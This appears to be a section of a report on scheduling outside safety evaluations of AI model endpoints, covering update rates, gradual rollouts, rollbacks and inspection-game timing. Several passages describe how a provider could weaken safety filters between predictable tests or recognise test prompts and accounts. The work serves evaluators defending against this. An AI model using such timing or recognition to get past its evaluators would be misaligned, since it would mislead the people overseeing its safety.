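For an irregular calendar, the paper suggests adding one visit at a time, always on the date that raises freshness most. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible freshness. An evaluator choosing two dates out of twelve can instead compare all 66 pairs.

Evaluators can use vendors' announcements, like a calendar, to decide when to test. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek wrote that the official release of V4-Pro would follow soon, and released it 13 days later. An evaluator with a V4-Pro test planned for early August should have postponed it. Together AI gives three days' notice before it redirects a model name to an upgraded model, and its definition of an upgrade includes safety tuning. A release meant to change safety behaviour can therefore appear under an existing name, with just enough notice for an evaluator to schedule a test.

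When a vendor doesn't announce releases, it is risky to assume that they are regular. The nine gaps between releases under deepseek-chat ranged from 7 to 150 days, and their standard deviation was 0.72 times their average. For a Poisson process, that ratio approaches 1 over many gaps, but about a quarter of Poisson histories with only nine gaps would have a ratio of 0.72 or lower.

Updates can also be less regular than a Poisson model predicts. In the paper's data from the 1998 Nagano Olympics website, some pages had many short gaps between updates and a few very long ones. Some of these were modelled with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a gap longer than t is (b/(b + t))ᵃ. If an endpoint with 2.2 changes a year followed this pattern with a = 1.5, it would change at a rate of 6.6 a year just after an update and 1.2 a year after twelve months without one. A new version would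 have a 0.63 probability of lasting 30 days, compared with 0.83 under the Poisson model. Under this pattern, the evaluator should wait a few weeks after an update before running a full evaluation, and test endpoints less often when they have not changed for a long time.

### Did updates become more frequent in 2026?

The evidence is mixed. Together removed 47 models on 13 dates between 1 January and 22 October 2025, and 70 models on 23 dates in the same period of 2026. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the number of dates about 13% of the time. Removals are also an imperfect measure, because Together may have been serving more models in 2026, and requests to a removed model normally fail instead of silently getting another model's answers.

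DeepSeek's main chat model changed slightly less often after December 2025. Until then it had changed 5.8 times a year. The next four changes came at a rate of 4.6 a year, if we count deepseek-chat, deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-flash as the same model under successive names. The gaps between changes shrank from 144 days to 98, 41 and 37, but they had also shrunk in 2025, from 150 days to 32 and 7, before lengthening again.

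The two field studies by Chauvin and colleagues can't settle the question either, because they used different tests on different sets of endpoints. Nobody has published repeated measurements of the same endpoints over both years.

An evaluator who suspects a trend can give older data less weight. If each year counts half as much as the next, an endpoint with two changes in the first year and six in the second has an estimated rate of (6 + 0.5 × 2)/(1 + 0.5), or 4.7 changes a year, instead of 4. The weighted estimate responds faster to a trend, but it varies more because it relies on less data.

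If every change rate doubled, the best achievable freshness for the three-endpoint fleet with six evaluations a year would fall from 0.62 to 0.48. Keeping the old schedule would give 0.46, so most of the loss comes from the faster changes rather than the outdated schedule. The new optimal schedule would also reduce testing of the fastest-changing endpoint from 2.5 evaluations a year to 0.5. A minimum testing frequency matters more when change rates are rising, because the increase can push an endpoint towards the cut-off without anyone deciding to stop testing it.

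### When only some users get the new version

During a gradual rollout, the provider sends a growing share f of requests to a new version. The old evaluation is valid for the remaining 1 − f, so its freshness is a fraction rather than a yes or no. If f grows at a constant rate over four weeks, the old evaluation is valid for as many requests in total as it would be if the provider switched all requests at the two-week point.

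Some splits last much longer than a rollout. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that a provider might choose between variants by query type. Abraham and Bucknall did not try to measure routing in their survey, because none of the providers discloses in its API responses which route a request took.

Testing in the middle of a rollout can give a failure rate that describes neither version. Suppose the old version fails 1% of safety tests, the new one fails 5%, and 16% of requests go to the new one. The expected failure rate is 0.84 × 1% + 0.16 × 5%, or about 1.6%. This is a fair average for all users, but it doesn't show that some of them face five times the old failure rate.

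A change test can miss the new version entirely. To have a 95% chance of reaching a version that serves a share f of requests, the evaluator needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f)

independent requests. That is 18 requests if f is 16%, and 373 if f is 0.8%. B3IT sends 15 per check, so it would reach a version with a 0.8% share in only about one check in nine, and a single odd reply would not trigger an alarm anyway. If the provider keeps each customer on the same version, even hundreds of requests from one account count as a single draw. The evaluator then needs several accounts, preferably in different regions.

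If a rollout is short, the simplest option is to wait until it finishes. If it stops at 10%, a new evaluation would apply to only a tenth of requests, so it should count for about a tenth of its usual value in the schedule. The evaluator should keep the old result for the other 90% and publish both, with the estimated share of requests each covers. A new version that may be dangerous is an exception, because the harm to the 10% could outweigh everything else.

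### Keeping old results for rollbacks

When a provider withdraws a faulty update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the evaluation from before the update describes the current model again. But the freshness formulas count the update and its reversal as two changes and treat the old result as stale after the first.

Suppose an endpoint has 1.6 lasting changes a year, plus 0.3 faulty updates that the provider reverses after a week. Counting each faulty update and its reversal separately, that makes 2.2 changes a year. With two evaluations a year, the standard formula gives a freshness of 0.61, but the result on file is right 68% of the time. An evaluator who runs a full evaluation after every change would also run up to 0.6 unnecessary evaluations a year.

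Evaluators should therefore keep past results instead of overwriting them. Each result needs the dates when it applied and a record that can identify the version later. With B3IT, that record is the set of tie prompts and the replies to them. Even a small update usually breaks the ties, so if the old prompts start to produce the old mixture of replies again, the provider has probably restored the old version. To notice this, the evaluator has to keep sending those prompts after the update. Hourly checks cost about 50 cents a year at the field study's prices.

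Replicate still lets customers call older versions by their content hashes, so an evaluator can test a version that it missed at the time. Together AI lets customers deploy some redirected models on dedicated hardware, which also allows late testing, but the filters and settings may differ from those of the shared service.

A provider might restore a model's old weights but keep a new system prompt or classifier, so a matching model does not prove that the safeguards are the same. The evaluator should run the short safety suite before marking the old evaluation as current.

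### When the provider knows the test dates

All the schedules so far assume that the timing of changes doesn't depend on when the evaluator tests. *Imperfect Inspection Games* distinguishes reliability theory, in which an inspector only has to find the best schedule for detecting random failures with known probabilities, from inspection games, in which someone chooses when to break the rules and can base that choice on the schedule. *Inspection Games over Time* argues that inspectors must assume violations are planned strategically.

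Suppose an evaluator tests an endpoint on the first day of every January and July. The provider could loosen an expensive safety filter the day after each test and restore it the day before the next. Every test would be accurate, but the published score would be wrong for almost the entire year. There is no evidence that any provider has done this, but a fixed public timetable would make it easy.

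Random dates remove the provider's safe periods. If tests follow a Poisson process with rate ξ, the chance of a test in the next week is always the same, even the day after a test. Let g be what the provider gains per year from the weaker filter, P its loss if a test exposes the change, and d the probability that a test detects it. The weaker filter is unprofitable at every moment if

ξdP > g.

If a provider gains $1 million a year by removing a filter, and each of two yearly tests is certain to detect the removal, the loss per detection has to exceed $500,000 to deter it. If the tests fall on fixed dates, even a far larger penalty would not deter a provider that restores the filter before each test.

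Whether inspections should be random can depend on what the inspected party's effort achieves. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) analyses an employer who checks whether a worker is making an effort and fires the worker if not. Regular inspections are best if effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Maintaining safeguards is closer to delaying breakdowns. Nuclear inspectors also use unpredictable dates, and Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) model unannounced inspections at facilities in the European Union. The inspector's best strategy was the same in both versions of their game, although the operator's was not.

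The price of random dates is lower freshness, because some gaps become very long. Let L be the average of exp(−Δ × gap) over the evaluator's possible gaps. This is the probability that no change occurs between two tests. If the provider ignores the test dates, average freshness is

F = (1 − L)ξ/Δ.

A provider might also hold back its updates and release them just after each test. The new result is stale immediately unless no update was waiting. If the gaps are independent of one another, average freshness is L. The table shows both cases for an endpoint with 2.2 changes and an average of two evaluations a year.

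| Gap between evaluations | Freshness if the provider ignores test dates | Freshness if it releases updates just after tests | Share of time the provider knows no test is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six months | 0.61 | 0.33 | Nearly all |
| Random, three to nine months | 0.59 | 0.35 | Half |
| Random, zero to twelve months | 0.54 | 0.40 | None |
| Poisson, six months on average | 0.48 | 0.48 | None |

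Fully random (Poisson) timing lowers freshness by 0.13 compared with even spacing, and the evaluator would need 3.4 evaluations a year instead of two to make up the difference. But the provider then gains nothing by timing its updates around the evaluations. For an evaluator who cares only about freshness, Poisson timing is better than even spacing only if they think there is at least a 48% chance that the provider times its updates this way. Small random shifts to an even schedule reduce freshness only slightly, but they offer little protection, because a provider that sees a test still knows that no other test will come for three months.

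A cheaper compromise is to keep the full evaluations evenly spaced and run the short safety suite at random times. Four runs of the 280-prompt suite a year cost about half as much as one full evaluation of 2,300 prompts, which leaves enough budget for 1.5 full evaluations a year. These give a freshness of 0.53 if the provider doesn't time its updates around them. Each run of the suite has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 5%, so a provider that weakened its safeguards this much would face the equivalent of 3.2 random inspections a year. The suite would miss most smaller changes.

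The evaluator also has to avoid running out of tests. An inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a random strategy, but only "as long as inspections remain", according to the abstract of a talk by the mathematician Bernhard von Stengel, published by MS2Discovery. If an evaluator always runs exactly two tests a year on random days, the second takes place at the end of August on average. A provider that counts the tests then knows it won't be tested again for the remaining four months. The evaluator can avoid this by drawing the gap between tests at random, without fixing the number of tests each endpoint gets per year.

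Unlike a nuclear inspector, an outside evaluator can test through an ordinary customer account without the provider noticing. If it also varies the delay before it publishes, the provider can't predict the tests or react to them, and the evaluator can keep its tests evenly spaced without making its results more out of date. This fails if the provider recognises the test prompts or the account, so the evaluator should change both from time to time.
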